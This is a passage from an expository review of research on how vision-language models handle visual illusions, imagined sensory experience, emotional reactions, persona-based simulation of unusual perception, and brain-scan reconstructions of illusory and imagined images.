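- **Original:** equal lines with arrowheads and tails.
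- **Inverted:** unequal lines with arrowheads and tails.
- **Original control:** equal lines with nothing at the ends.
- **Inverted control:** unequal lines with nothing at the ends.

The arrowheads and tails are the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. The controls leave them out, which shows how well a model can compare the lines when the figure doesn't look like a famous illusion.

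The question was always about the physical picture, for example "Are the two black lines of equal length?" The researchers also asked the opposite question, whether the lines were different in length, and counted a picture as correct only if the model got both right. A model that always answers yes would score zero, and one that guesses each answer at random would score about 25%.

| Model | Original | Inverted | Original control | Inverted control | R |
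|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17% | 17.83% | 91.72% | 23.83% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |

Average scores over the original and inverted illusions don't show these differences. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09%, but GPT-5 got nearly all its points from the originals.

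The last column is the illusion multiplier, R. It divides the loss of accuracy on the illusions by the loss on the controls:

R = |original − inverted| / |original control − inverted control|.

GPT-5 lost 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points on the illusions and 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points on the controls, so R = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97. (Sun and colleagues also add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Making the two lines unequal reduced GPT-5's accuracy almost twice as much when the figure looked like a famous illusion as when it did not.

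If GPT-5 only had trouble seeing small differences, it should have lost about as much on the controls. It lost more when the inducers were present, so they must have something to do with the extra loss. But about half the loss occurs with no illusion in the picture, because GPT-5 also missed many differences between plain lines.

The inducers may have hidden the difference from GPT-5 as they can from a person, since tails can make a slightly shorter line look as long as its neighbour. To check, Sun and colleagues had people judge some of the pictures and found how strong a change had to be for about 95% of them to notice it. Many models kept giving the original answer well beyond that point, so a human-like illusion can't explain all of their errors. The curves behind this comparison are hard to interpret, though. GPT-5's accuracy on the inverted controls fell from 70% to 25% as the change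 became stronger, even though a bigger difference between two plain lines ought to be easier to see.

### Three explanations for the same mistake

Sun and colleagues argue that different models miss the change for different reasons. They attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding vision. Its accuracy on the inverted illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however strong the change was. GPT-5 also gave its usual answer when the researchers removed the lines and left only the arrowheads and tails. Sun and colleagues call this pure hallucination, which seems too strong. The model could answer only 1 for yes or 0 for no, so it couldn't object that the lines were missing, and the arrowheads and tails still marked off two distances it could compare.

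Sun and colleagues propose that memory and vision compete in Claude Opus 4.1. Its accuracy on the inverted illusions rose from 22% to 40% as the change became stronger, so the picture had some influence. They also cite its R of about 1, which is ambiguous because a model whose memory played no part in the drop would also have an R of 1. The explanation does not cover every Claude model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the inverted illusions than on the originals, which they take as a sign that it relies more on the picture.

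The Qwen models seem to have weaker vision. They got only 11% to 30% of the inverted controls right, so their accuracy could not fall much further when the inducers were restored, and R was below 1 for all of them. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also had trouble with the questions, giving the same answer to "same?" and "different?" in 47% of cases.

All three explanations are inferences from patterns of answers, not from anything the researchers observed inside the models. An experiment with instructions gives a better idea of what GPT-5 could do. Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and typical patterns and to judge only by what they could directly perceive. The results for GPT-5 on the size illusions were:

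| Picture | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 14% |
| Inverted | 2% | 66% |
| Original control | 100% | 100% |
| Inverted control | 60% | 65% |

GPT-5 could evidently detect many of the differences it had been missing, but it now also reported differences in the original illusions, where there are none. Sun and colleagues describe this as an all-or-nothing switch from recalling the answer to looking at the picture.

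With the instruction, GPT-5 still judged every control pair of plain equal lines or circles correctly and made new mistakes only when the inducers were present, so the instruction didn't simply make it more likely to answer "different". The inducers may distort the model's comparison much as they distort a person's, with recall normally hiding the effect. Or the warning about typical patterns may have led GPT-5 to treat anything that looked like a famous illusion as a likely trick. If the inducers do distort its comparison, GPT-5 should judge the line with tails to be longer. VI-Probe can't test this, because it records whether a model judges the lines to be different but not which one it judges to be longer.

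### Asking how the picture looks

Watanabe (2026), whose group ran the PredNet experiments, tested whether models respond to the picture or recall the answer in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 classic illusions, varying their colours, sizes and layouts so that no model could have seen these exact images. Each illusion came in a normal version with its usual inducers, a control version with none, and a reversed version with the inducers the other way round. In a reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the arrowheads and tails change places. The lines are still equal, but the one that usually looks shorter should now look longer.

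He asked about each picture in eight ways, which he calls an instruction ladder:

| Wording | What the prompt says, for the Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| False fact | One line is slightly longer (untrue). Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | Don't be fooled by appearances. Which looks longer? |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | This is an illusion. Which looks longer? |
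| Kind | This is an illusion of length. Which looks longer? |
| Name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Which looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer? |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer). The models had to reply with one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". With three paraphrases of each wording and 16 repetitions, this came to 460,800 answers.

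| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% |

Nearly all of the difference came from changing the question. Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called did not reduce the illusion answers. Similarly, a person who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer.

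The warning is an exception because it reduced the illusion answers even though the question was still about appearance. The effect was strongest when the models could think first. A warning doesn't change how the lines look to a person, so it shouldn't change an answer that only reports how they look. But a person might also take the warning as a hint that the experimenter wants the answer "same".

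### Telling a response from a habit

The percentages above don't show that the models responded to the inducers. The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" presupposes that one line does, and a model that tends not to answer "same" may default to one particular answer. If that answer is "top", its answers will match the illusion whenever the top line should look longer.

Watanabe's direction measure, D, cancels such habits. It ignores the "same" answers and takes the share of the rest that name the side the illusion favours:

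D = illusion side / (illusion side + other side).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about normal pictures, where the top line should look longer, and 100 about reversed pictures, where the bottom line should. The table gives the answers of two imaginary models as top / bottom / same.

| | Normal | Reversed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to say "top" | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 | (60 + 20) / 160 = 0.50 |
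| Follows the inducers | 60 / 20 / 20 | 20 / 60 / 20 | (60 + 60) / 160 = 0.75 |

On the normal pictures the two models look identical. Only the reversed pictures tell them apart.

Even after being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking had an average D of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96), so its answers mostly switched sides when the inducers did. Haiku without thinking had a D of 0.55. It often gave illusion answers, but the side it named depended little on the inducers.

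D only works for questions with two sides. For yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle, Watanabe took the share of illusion answers on the illusions and subtracted the share on the controls. If a model reports a triangle in 95% of both the illusions and the controls, the difference is zero, so the illusion has no measurable effect.

He counted an illusion as stimulus-driven if the confidence interval for D was entirely above 0.5 and at least a tenth of the answers named a side, or if the interval for the yes/no difference was entirely above zero. After the models were told the truth, 16 of the 25 illusions met this standard for Sonnet with thinking, 13 for Sonnet without, 14 for Haiku with thinking and 6 for Haiku without. The Müller-Lyer figure and the checker shadow met it in every setting except Haiku without thinking.

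For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control pictures as well. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that nobody drew. In the control, the notches face outwards, so people see no triangle, but the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. Sonnet reported it more often for the controls than for the illusion. The Fraser spiral (really a set of circles), the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern gave similar results. Before the main experiment, Watanabe checked summaries of the models' thinking and found that the models named the illusion and its typical answer before giving their own, which is the kind of recall Ullman described.

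The fifth figure was the rotating snakes. All the models said that the control pictures rotate, although people see them as still, but the models differed on direction. Haiku chose the same direction for every picture. Sonnet with thinking nearly always named the direction people see in each version, with a D of 0.99 under the neutral wording, so it responded to the order of light and dark in the pattern. Sonnet may have recalled that the snakes move but worked out the direction from the picture.

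The false facts also test whether the picture matters. Watanabe told the models that the line the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer, and most of the answers that named a side still followed the illusion (D between 0.81 and 0.87). The models could have been reacting to the words "even so", which suggest that the right answer is the opposite of what the prompt has just claimed. But on the control pictures, which had no illusion, 84% of Sonnet's answers named the line in the false statement, so it was the inducers that led Sonnet to contradict the statement on the illusion pictures. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the statement even on the controls, so its result is weaker evidence that the picture matters.

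### Do the two studies disagree?

GPT-5 seemed to ignore what was in front of it, while Sonnet's answers followed the details of new drawings. The results are easier to reconcile once one compares the pictures. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the two studies used these combinations:

| Picture | VI-Probe | Instruction ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lines, usual inducers | Yes | Yes |
| Equal lines, inducers swapped | No | Yes |
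| Unequal lines, with inducers | Yes | No |
| Equal lines, no inducers | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal lines, no inducers | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 failed on unequal lines with inducers, which Watanabe did not test. His only pictures with a real difference, of 10%, were plain control figures. The models chose the larger side in 77% to 100% of those cases, so they could detect a difference of that size without an illusion. But whenever he showed an illusion and asked for the physical fact, the correct answer was the well-known one, so a model that had memorised "the lines are really equal" would do as well as Sonnet did. Like GPT-5's 91.72% on the original illusions, Sonnet's near-perfect record on the physical question could therefore come from recall, and it doesn't show whether Sonnet would have noticed unequal lines in an illusion.

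VI-Probe, by contrast, has no questions about how a figure looks. GPT-5's sharp drop in performance therefore shows that it is poor at checking familiar figures, but not whether it could have described their appearance. The instruction to rely on direct perception was the closest to such a question, and with it GPT-5 reported differences in the original illusions.

The studies also score answers differently. Sun and colleagues marked answers against the physical truth and required two consistent ones, while Watanabe measured agreement with how the figures appear to people and, for D, discarded every "same" answer. The models tested in VI-Probe are also older, and nobody has reported results for GPT-5 on Watanabe's ladder or for Sonnet 5.5 on VI-Probe. An experimenter could remove most of the differences between the studies by adding unequal lines to Watanabe's illusions and asking both questions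 about them.

### A learned rule can also follow the picture

Swapping the inducers rules out recall of a fixed answer, such as "the top line", but the model could still be applying a rule it has read, such as "the line with tails looks longer". If it finds the tails in a new drawing and names that line, it will be right about both normal and reversed figures and have a D of 1. A person who had never seen the illusion could do the same after being told the rule. In both cases the answer depends on the picture, but neither the model nor the person needs to represent one line as looking longer.

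Watanabe writes that the models' answers about what is in a figure differ from their answers about how it looks, much as people's do. But he accepts that his data cannot show whether the models are responding to the picture or have learned how people describe such figures.

The results for the rotating snakes give some support to the idea of a rule. Under the neutral wording, thinking raised Sonnet's D from 0.61 to 0.99, as though the model were working out the direction, whereas people see the snakes turn without reasoning about them. However, Sonnet reached 0.94 without thinking when the prompt stated the truth, so it doesn't always need to reason.

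The failures are harder to explain by a rule. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie between converging rails, and the one nearer the point where the rails meet looks longer. Textbooks explain this as often as they explain the Müller-Lyer figure, but Sonnet's D was at or near 0.5 for it. A model that saw as people do should have got it right, and so should a model that applied textbook rules, unless it could not tell from the drawing which way the rails converged.

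The drawing may have been at fault instead. Shinozaki and colleagues dropped their own Ponzo picture because only 28.9% of their participants saw the lines as unequal. Watanabe collected no human data and took the direction of each illusion from earlier research, so he can't say whether his Ponzo figures fool anyone, or whether Sonnet's 16 illusions are the ones that affect people most. Both of his models come from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently. Their one-word answers give the direction of an illusion but not its size.

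A model would have fewer rules to apply to pictures that no textbook explains. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* with IllusionReasoning, a set of 650 unedited photographs of real-world illusions. One shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, which people at first take for a real car. The researchers kept a photograph only if three annotators' first impressions matched the recorded misperception. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The photographs may be more familiar to the models than the researchers intended, because the researchers found them by searching the web for "optical illusions in the real world", and pages that come up for that phrase often explain the trick.

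These scores mostly reward knowing what is really there, so a model that mistakes the painted car for a real one is marked wrong for sharing people's first impression. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the models to describe the photographs, and sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human impression, the physical truth or neither clearly. Depending on the model, about 30% to 60% of descriptions matched neither clearly. Most of these avoided the illusion and described something safer. But some mentioned both possibilities, as a person might after being fooled by the van and then working out the trick.

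## Can a model tell what a scene would feel, sound or smell like to a person?

Researchers can check a model's answer about an illusion against either what is physically in the picture or what most people report seeing. A question such as "What would this church smell like?" is harder to grade because people can give different answers without being wrong. Looking at the same photograph of a church, one person might imagine incense and another damp stone. Researchers can therefore only test whether a model's answer falls within the range of answers that people give.

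Some questions about smell have an answer key. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,010 of them. In one task, models chose the more pleasant of two compounds, and the key came from people's average ratings. A photograph of a church comes with neither a list of compounds nor an average rating. The best model answered 64.4% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Models scored about 7 percentage points higher when the prompt named the compounds than when it gave their molecular structures, so they seem to rely mostly on what people have written about named substances.

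### Forty photographs and fifteen tasks

*The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 VLMs with 2,043 people on 40 photographs of ordinary places. The photographs came from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have trained on them. For each photograph, ten people did each of 15 tasks. In the sensory tasks, they imagined being in the scene and described what they would hear, smell, feel and taste, and how loud and how hot or cold it would be. Other tasks covered basic facts (such as the type of place and the objects in it), possible actions, emotional reactions, and how the scene might change.

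The researchers compared the descriptions with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance (d) between a model's descriptions and the human ones means little by itself, because people's descriptions also differ from each other. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore set two bounds for each photograph. For the lower bound, they left out one person at a time and measured how far that person's description was from the average of the others. For the upper bound, they measured how far descriptions of one photograph were from the average descriptions of other photographs, and took a value near the top of that range. The human-calibrated distance is

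(d − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound).

If d is 0.40, the lower bound is 0.30 and the upper bound is 0.80, the score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20. The model is then a fifth of the way from ordinary human disagreement to describing the wrong place. A model that scores 0 is as close to people as people are to each other.

When the models got the same instructions as the people, their answers on basic facts were a distance of about 0.18 from the human ones. The distance was 0.16 greater for sensory descriptions and 0.17 greater for descriptions of possible actions. The researchers then refined the instructions with the help of GPT-4o-mini to get more human-like replies. This lowered the sensory distance by 0.27, which was enough to close the gap. Newer models also did better on the sensory tasks.

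Neither set of reworded instructions reliably helped with possible actions. Rosenberg and colleagues also found no clear improvement in newer models on these tasks, but this evidence is weaker. Their estimate of the improvement was positive, and its confidence interval (−0.002 to 0.06) overlaps heavily with the one for the sensory tasks (0.01 to 0.07). The newest models they tested are from 2025, so later ones may do better on both kinds of task.

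### How a bland description can score well

A description can resemble the human ones because it is generic. Suppose some of the ten people mention incense in the church, some cold stone and some echoing footsteps. A paragraph that mentions all three will be close to the average of the ten descriptions, even though nobody wrote anything like it.

The models' descriptions averaged 56.3 words, compared with 14.4 for people's, which left plenty of room for such lists. Their wording was also less varied than people's when compared at the same length. Their tone was more positive, averaging 26 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 10 for people. A model that makes most places sound pleasant will probably be less accurate about unpleasant ones, such as a damp basement.

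The human-calibrated distance helps to detect blandness because it falls below zero when a model's descriptions are closer to the human average than individual people's are. A negative score therefore means that the model's descriptions are unusually typical, not that they are better than a person's. Scores were negative in 37.4% of the sensory cases but only 14.0% of those about basic facts. The refined instructions made negative scores more common, so part of the improvement they brought may have come from blander answers rather than a better idea of how the places sound or smell. In another 8.6% of the sensory cases, the distance was above 1, which means the model was further from people than a description of a different place would be.

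Embedding models can also miss errors that would be obvious to a person. They may treat opposites as similar, like the models that put "sugarless" close to "sugary", so "it would be very quiet" might score fairly well for a street that people describe as very loud.

The people in the experiment were also looking at photographs, so they had to imagine the smells and sounds. A low distance shows only that a model's guesses resemble people's guesses, and both could be wrong about the place.

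Researchers can check a VLM's guesses about a scene's smells against real smell data. *What Images Cannot Say* (2026) describes a network that learned to match smell data with images. After training with images alone, its top five choices included the right match 12.1% of the time. This rose to 14.3% when the researchers added text that included the scene's context and a VLM's guesses about its smells. The gain is small and may come partly from the context, but it suggests that the guesses contain some information about what was in the air.

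### Why were possible actions harder?

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordances" for the actions that a place makes possible. He held that people perceive affordances directly, so that a chair looks like something to sit on. If he was right, a model that misses a scene's affordances misses part of how the scene looks to a person.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six explanations for the gap in a second experiment. The prompts for these tasks were not longer than the others, and the models did not hedge more or give more generic answers. To test whether the models had failed to work out the layout from the photographs, the researchers replaced the photographs with written descriptions. One described an altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow stairs. Six models, one from each family, described where to sit and how to walk through the scene. Their average distance rose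 from 0.16 with the photographs to 0.22 with the text. People who read the same text scored 0.11, so the text contained much of what they needed.

Telling the models that they were standing where the camera was improved their results by only 0.007 overall, mostly for sitting. The researchers also analysed captions from two collections of 12 million images each. The captions often described where things were but, unlike WikiHow's instructions, rarely addressed a "you" who might use them.

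Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that people seldom write down what is obvious to anyone with a body, such as the fact that you can sit on a low wall. The second is that some of this knowledge may come only from moving around in three dimensions. The captions are weak evidence for the first explanation because how-to articles address the reader by design, and the researchers doubt that this explanation is sufficient on its own. The evidence for the second is mostly that other explanations failed. A stronger test would compare two otherwise similar models, only one of which had learned by moving through real or simulated places.

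### Predicting how a picture makes people feel

Emotional reactions are easier to score than descriptions of smells, because psychologists have collected ratings of how strongly particular pictures affect viewers. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) used three such collections, totaling 1,676 pictures. Seven VLMs rated how much of a given emotion each picture would cause in an average person. Their ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the collection.

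The table shows some results for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, on a collection of AI-generated pictures. The last column gives the correlation between the ratings from two halves of the human group.

| Reaction | Gemini 3 Flash | Two halves of the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sadness | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Awe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Amusement | 0.65 | 0.94 |
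| Arousal | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Arousal means how stirred up a viewer feels. People agree less about it than about disgust, but that isn't enough to explain the model's low score. By the square-root rule for noise ceilings, a model that predicted the true average ratings would reach a correlation of at least 0.83.

Nowicki and colleagues suggest that the causes of disgust and fear are usually visible in a picture, while arousal and surprise depend more on context. This would also explain how a model could do well without representing much about the feeling. If it recognises a wound and has learned from text that wounds disgust people, it can predict a high disgust rating.

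The correlations also don't show that the models tend to exaggerate. A model that rated every picture two points too high would still correlate perfectly with people. On one collection with a nine-point scale, the models' arousal ratings were off by about two points on average.

### Emotion maps and brain activity

A model could predict each rating well without relating emotions to one another as people do. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied these relationships using 2,180 videos chosen to evoke emotions. Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, processed the videos, while the language-only Llama 3.1 got written captions. Each model made millions of odd-one-out choices, which the researchers turned into a 30-dimensional map. They compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos.

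Qwen2-VL's map matched the similarities in brain activity better than Llama 3.1's map or maps based on people's own ratings of the videos. Du and colleagues conclude that learning from pictures brings a model closer to how the brain organises emotion, and that rating scales distort what people feel.

As in Xu and colleagues' study, the models differed in more than whether they had learned from pictures. A caption also leaves out most of what is in a video. Testing Qwen2-VL on the captions alone would have shown how much of its advantage came from receiving the videos as input.

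The comparison with people is also indirect, because the researchers simulated the human odd-one-out choices from earlier ratings of the videos on 34 emotions and 14 broader scales. Choices made by people doing the task might have matched the brain activity better than either model did. Some of Qwen2-VL's advantage was in the higher visual areas, where activity may reflect what a video shows more than how it makes someone feel.

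Which model did better also depends on the standard. When the researchers used the maps to sort the videos into the emotion categories that people had chosen, Llama 3.1 was slightly ahead, at 72% against 70%. Du and colleagues treat brain activity as the gold standard, but scientists learn which brain activity goes with which feeling partly from what people report. If a model matches the brain more closely but matches the reports no better, it is hard to interpret it as a better model of the experience.

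### The average person and a particular one

A prediction for the average person may be wrong for every individual. If half the visitors to a room find it stuffy and the other half find it chilly, their average rating could be "comfortable". To predict how the room feels to one visitor, a model needs information about that visitor.

Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, gender, country and mood. This had small and inconsistent effects on the models' predictions, and giving only age, gender and country generally made them worse than giving no background. They call the study an exploratory pilot because it covered only two models and one collection of pictures.

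A person's own judgements are more useful. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) reports that an AI system that had interviewed people predicted their ratings of pictures better than other people could, and better than their own later ratings did. The later ratings are noisy too, which makes the second result less surprising. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) found that VLMs' internal states also contain information that helps predict one person's taste.

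Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, compared giving models a description of a viewer with giving them examples of the viewer's choices. Viewers had looked at 30 subtitled television frames and, for each, chosen the better of two places to break the line. Chen gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol a persona for each viewer, an instruction to answer as a person of that viewer's age, gender, language, level of English and hearing. The personas did not bring the models' choices closer to the viewers'. When the models also saw ten of a viewer's choices, they correctly predicted 72% to 76% of the other twenty, about as many as a simple predictor with the same ten examples (74%). The examples worked just as well without the persona.

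The personas also did not reproduce differences between groups. All 19 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers preferred subtitles on two lines to subtitles on three, but only 14 of 27 hearing English viewers did. Every persona preferred two lines.

### People who see or imagine differently

People with unusual perception are a good test of whether a model can predict what an individual perceives, because the average viewer's answer is often wrong for them. Chen gave the same three models personas of 56 people with low vision, including each reader's diagnosis and the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart. The prompt gave the print size of each sentence as a number, and the models had to copy out the sentences and stop where that reader would. They mostly stopped at the size of the smallest letters, but people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, often need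 larger print for sentences than for single letters. The models could not predict who would read worse than expected from their eye-chart results, though a simple statistical formula partly could, using only the facts in the personas.

The models did somewhat better at simulating colour blindness, but only by repeating part of what textbooks say about it. They had to put 15 coloured caps in order of hue, as a person with a given type of colour blindness would. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right kind of order in 44 of 60 trials and GPT-6 Sol in only 13. Giving the textbook order for each type would have been right every time. The two better models usually gave the green-blind order when the persona was red-blind. When Chen left out the persona and changed the colours of the caps to imitate each type of colour blindness, all three models got at least 54 right. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models'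 Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) similarly found that models know a lot about colour blindness but answer as if they had normal colour vision when they have to simulate it.

Another of Chen's experiments shows that models can have this knowledge without using it in their answers. Chen showed 14 VLMs clear photographs and told them that they had poor eyesight. At the most severe level, the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects, although people who saw photographs with a matching amount of blur could only guess. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered every model's accuracy. But when Chen asked the three leading models how accurately people with such eyesight would name the objects, they predicted 80% to 98% of the drop in accuracy measured in people. The human results came from four people with normal vision, so they only approximate low vision.

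Illusions gave a similar result. The three models' own answers showed only 1% to 20% of the human effect, but their estimates of how many adults would choose each answer showed 65% to 85% of it. The models evidently contain a fair amount of information about how people in general respond. Instructing a model to answer as a particular person often fails to bring that information out, so a test that uses only personas will underestimate what the model represents about the average viewer.

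Differences in imagery are harder to test, because they may not affect performance. People with aphantasia can form only very faint mental images, or none. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) gave language models descriptions of aphantasia and of typical imagery, then asked them to rate how vivid various imagined scenes were. People's ratings were related to one another in similar ways across populations, but the models did not reproduce this pattern.

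*Artificial Phantasia* (2025) used a task that is meant to require mental images. The most advanced language models did well on it, and so did three people with aphantasia, one of whom had the 15th highest score among all participants. People's ratings of how vivid their imagery was did not predict their scores. The paper takes this as evidence that mental imagery may work more like a set of descriptions than like pictures. Another possible explanation is that people can solve the task without imagery. Either way, someone who sees vivid mental pictures and someone who sees none can get the same score, so a model trained only on the scores could not tell them apart.

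## Can an experience be simulated or reconstructed so that the person who had it recognises it?

A picture of what someone imagined could reveal more than their score on an imagery task, because they could say how close the picture comes. Researchers have tried to produce such pictures from brain scans, and to simulate hallucinations and the artificial vision that some blind people get from an implant. Fewer of these studies than one might expect have asked the people who had the experiences whether the results match.

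### Drawing an illusion from a brain scan

Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, scanned seven people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. The method has five steps:

1. Show each participant 3,200 ordinary photographs and record the activity in their visual cortex.
2. Give the same photographs to an object-recognition network and record how active its units are.
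3. For each unit, find a weighted sum of the brain measurements that predicts its activity. Together, these sums are the decoder.
4. Scan the participant while they look at an illusion, and let the decoder turn the scan into activity values for the network's units.
5. Pass these values to a generator, a second network that has learned to turn such values back into a picture.

The decoder learns only from photographs in which things mostly look the way they are. Like the photographs of rocks, these can't show whether the decoder recovers the stimulus or its appearance. Illusions can be used to test this, because people see a line or a colour that isn't in the stimulus.

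One illusion was the edge that people see between offset sets of parallel lines. The other was neon colour spreading, in which the red parts of a figure seem to tint the empty space between them. In the Ehrenstein version, black lines turn red towards the centre, and people see a transparent red disc. In the Varin version, four black discs contain red wedges, and the red seems to fill a rectangle.

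Software found the most prominent line direction in each reconstruction. When the illusory line was at right angles to the printed ones, this direction was closer to the illusory line than to them in 61% of 275 reconstructions. Participants also saw the printed lines, so the 61% does not measure accuracy. For comparison, the researchers made pictures without brain data by giving the generator the network's own response to the stimulus, with noise added. The share for these pictures was near zero. The share for reconstructions from brain activity also fell when they reduced the number of printed lines from 19 to 3, which weakens the illusion for people.

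The results for colour were mixed. The control for the Ehrenstein figure had the same red parts but thinner black lines, which breaks the illusion. In all seven participants, reconstructions of the illusion had more red in the empty area than reconstructions of the control. For the Varin figure, the reconstructions showed this difference in only three of the six people who saw it.

None of these reconstructions is a good likeness. The illusory direction often spread to parts of the picture where people see no such line, and the outer parts of the colour figures came out poorly. The participants had confirmed before the scans that they saw the illusions, but they did not judge the reconstructions.

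Asking the participants whether they recognised the reconstruction might not have helped much. Someone who had just looked at the printed lines would accept the original image as a perfect match, because it would produce the same illusion again, so a picture could pass the test merely by copying the stimulus. Analysing the pixels avoids this problem because the illusory line has to be in the picture itself. Recognition is a more useful test for dreams and hallucinations, where there is no stimulus to copy.

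### When the generator supplies the detail

A generator trained on photographs can produce a convincing photograph from almost any input. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that translate brain scans into features of pictures and captions, then use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from those features. For one method, they shuffled the brain measurements across the test pictures, so the scans no longer matched what the participant had seen. When they generated five pictures for each test picture and kept the one most like it, as the original study had done, the results still looked convincing.

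Much of this is due to the photographs. Both methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues found that its photographs fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and that the training and test sets share these groups. If the decoder identifies only "giraffe", the generator can still draw a realistic one. When the researchers removed a whole group from the training set, the decoder often failed to place any test picture from that group correctly. On another dataset, designed to avoid this overlap, the methods drew realistic but wrong pictures, even when the participant had looked at a simple geometric shape.

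A common way of scoring reconstructions hides the problem. It asks whether a reconstruction is more like the right picture than like another picture from the test set. Suppose the test set has k groups of equal size, and a decoder always gets the group right but nothing else. It wins every comparison with a picture from a different group and half of those within the group, so its accuracy is

1 − 1/(2k).

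*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, gives a more general version of this formula. The decoder scores 95% with 10 groups and almost 99% with 40, without recovering anything about the particular picture.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the image generators without brain data. They gave each generator the true features of a picture, as a perfect decoder would, and checked whether it reproduced the picture. The text-guided methods produced a picture of the same kind of thing, but it looked different. Better brain scans could not fix this, because the loss happens after decoding. An older method, which adjusts an image's pixels until its features match the decoded ones, passed the test. That method comes from Shirakawa and colleagues' own laboratory, so an independent comparison would be useful.

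In the later paper *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) express the objection as a ratio. They divide the probability of a convincing result when a reconstruction carries information from the brain by the probability of the same result when it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, so realistic pictures are very weak evidence that the reconstructions are genuine. Now suppose the test is to pick the right picture out of 100 similar candidates, and genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time. The ratio is then 90.

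The illusion study withstands the objection fairly well. A generator that tended to add lines and colours on its own would also have added them when given the stimulus's own features, and when participants looked at the control figures. Cheng and colleagues also tried other generators, and the illusory lines and colours came out much the same, although one generator, a diffusion model, added flower-like shapes.

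### Pictures of what someone imagines

Imagined content is harder to test, because only the person imagining it can compare it with a reconstruction. Researchers therefore usually ask participants to memorise pictures beforehand and recall them on cue, then score each reconstruction against the memorised picture.

Zhang and colleagues collected published results for several systems trained on scans of people looking at photographs. Human raters saw two reconstructions and chose the one that matched the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

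| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81% | 74% | 88% | 83% |
| MindEye1 | 79% | 71% | 89% | 82% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72% | 68% | 88% | 83% |
| iCNN | 76% | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| MindEye2 | 76% | 50% | 91% | 65% |

MindEye2 was the best system at reconstructing scenes that people were looking at and the worst at reconstructing scenes they imagined. A system's success with what people see is therefore a poor guide to its success with what they imagine.

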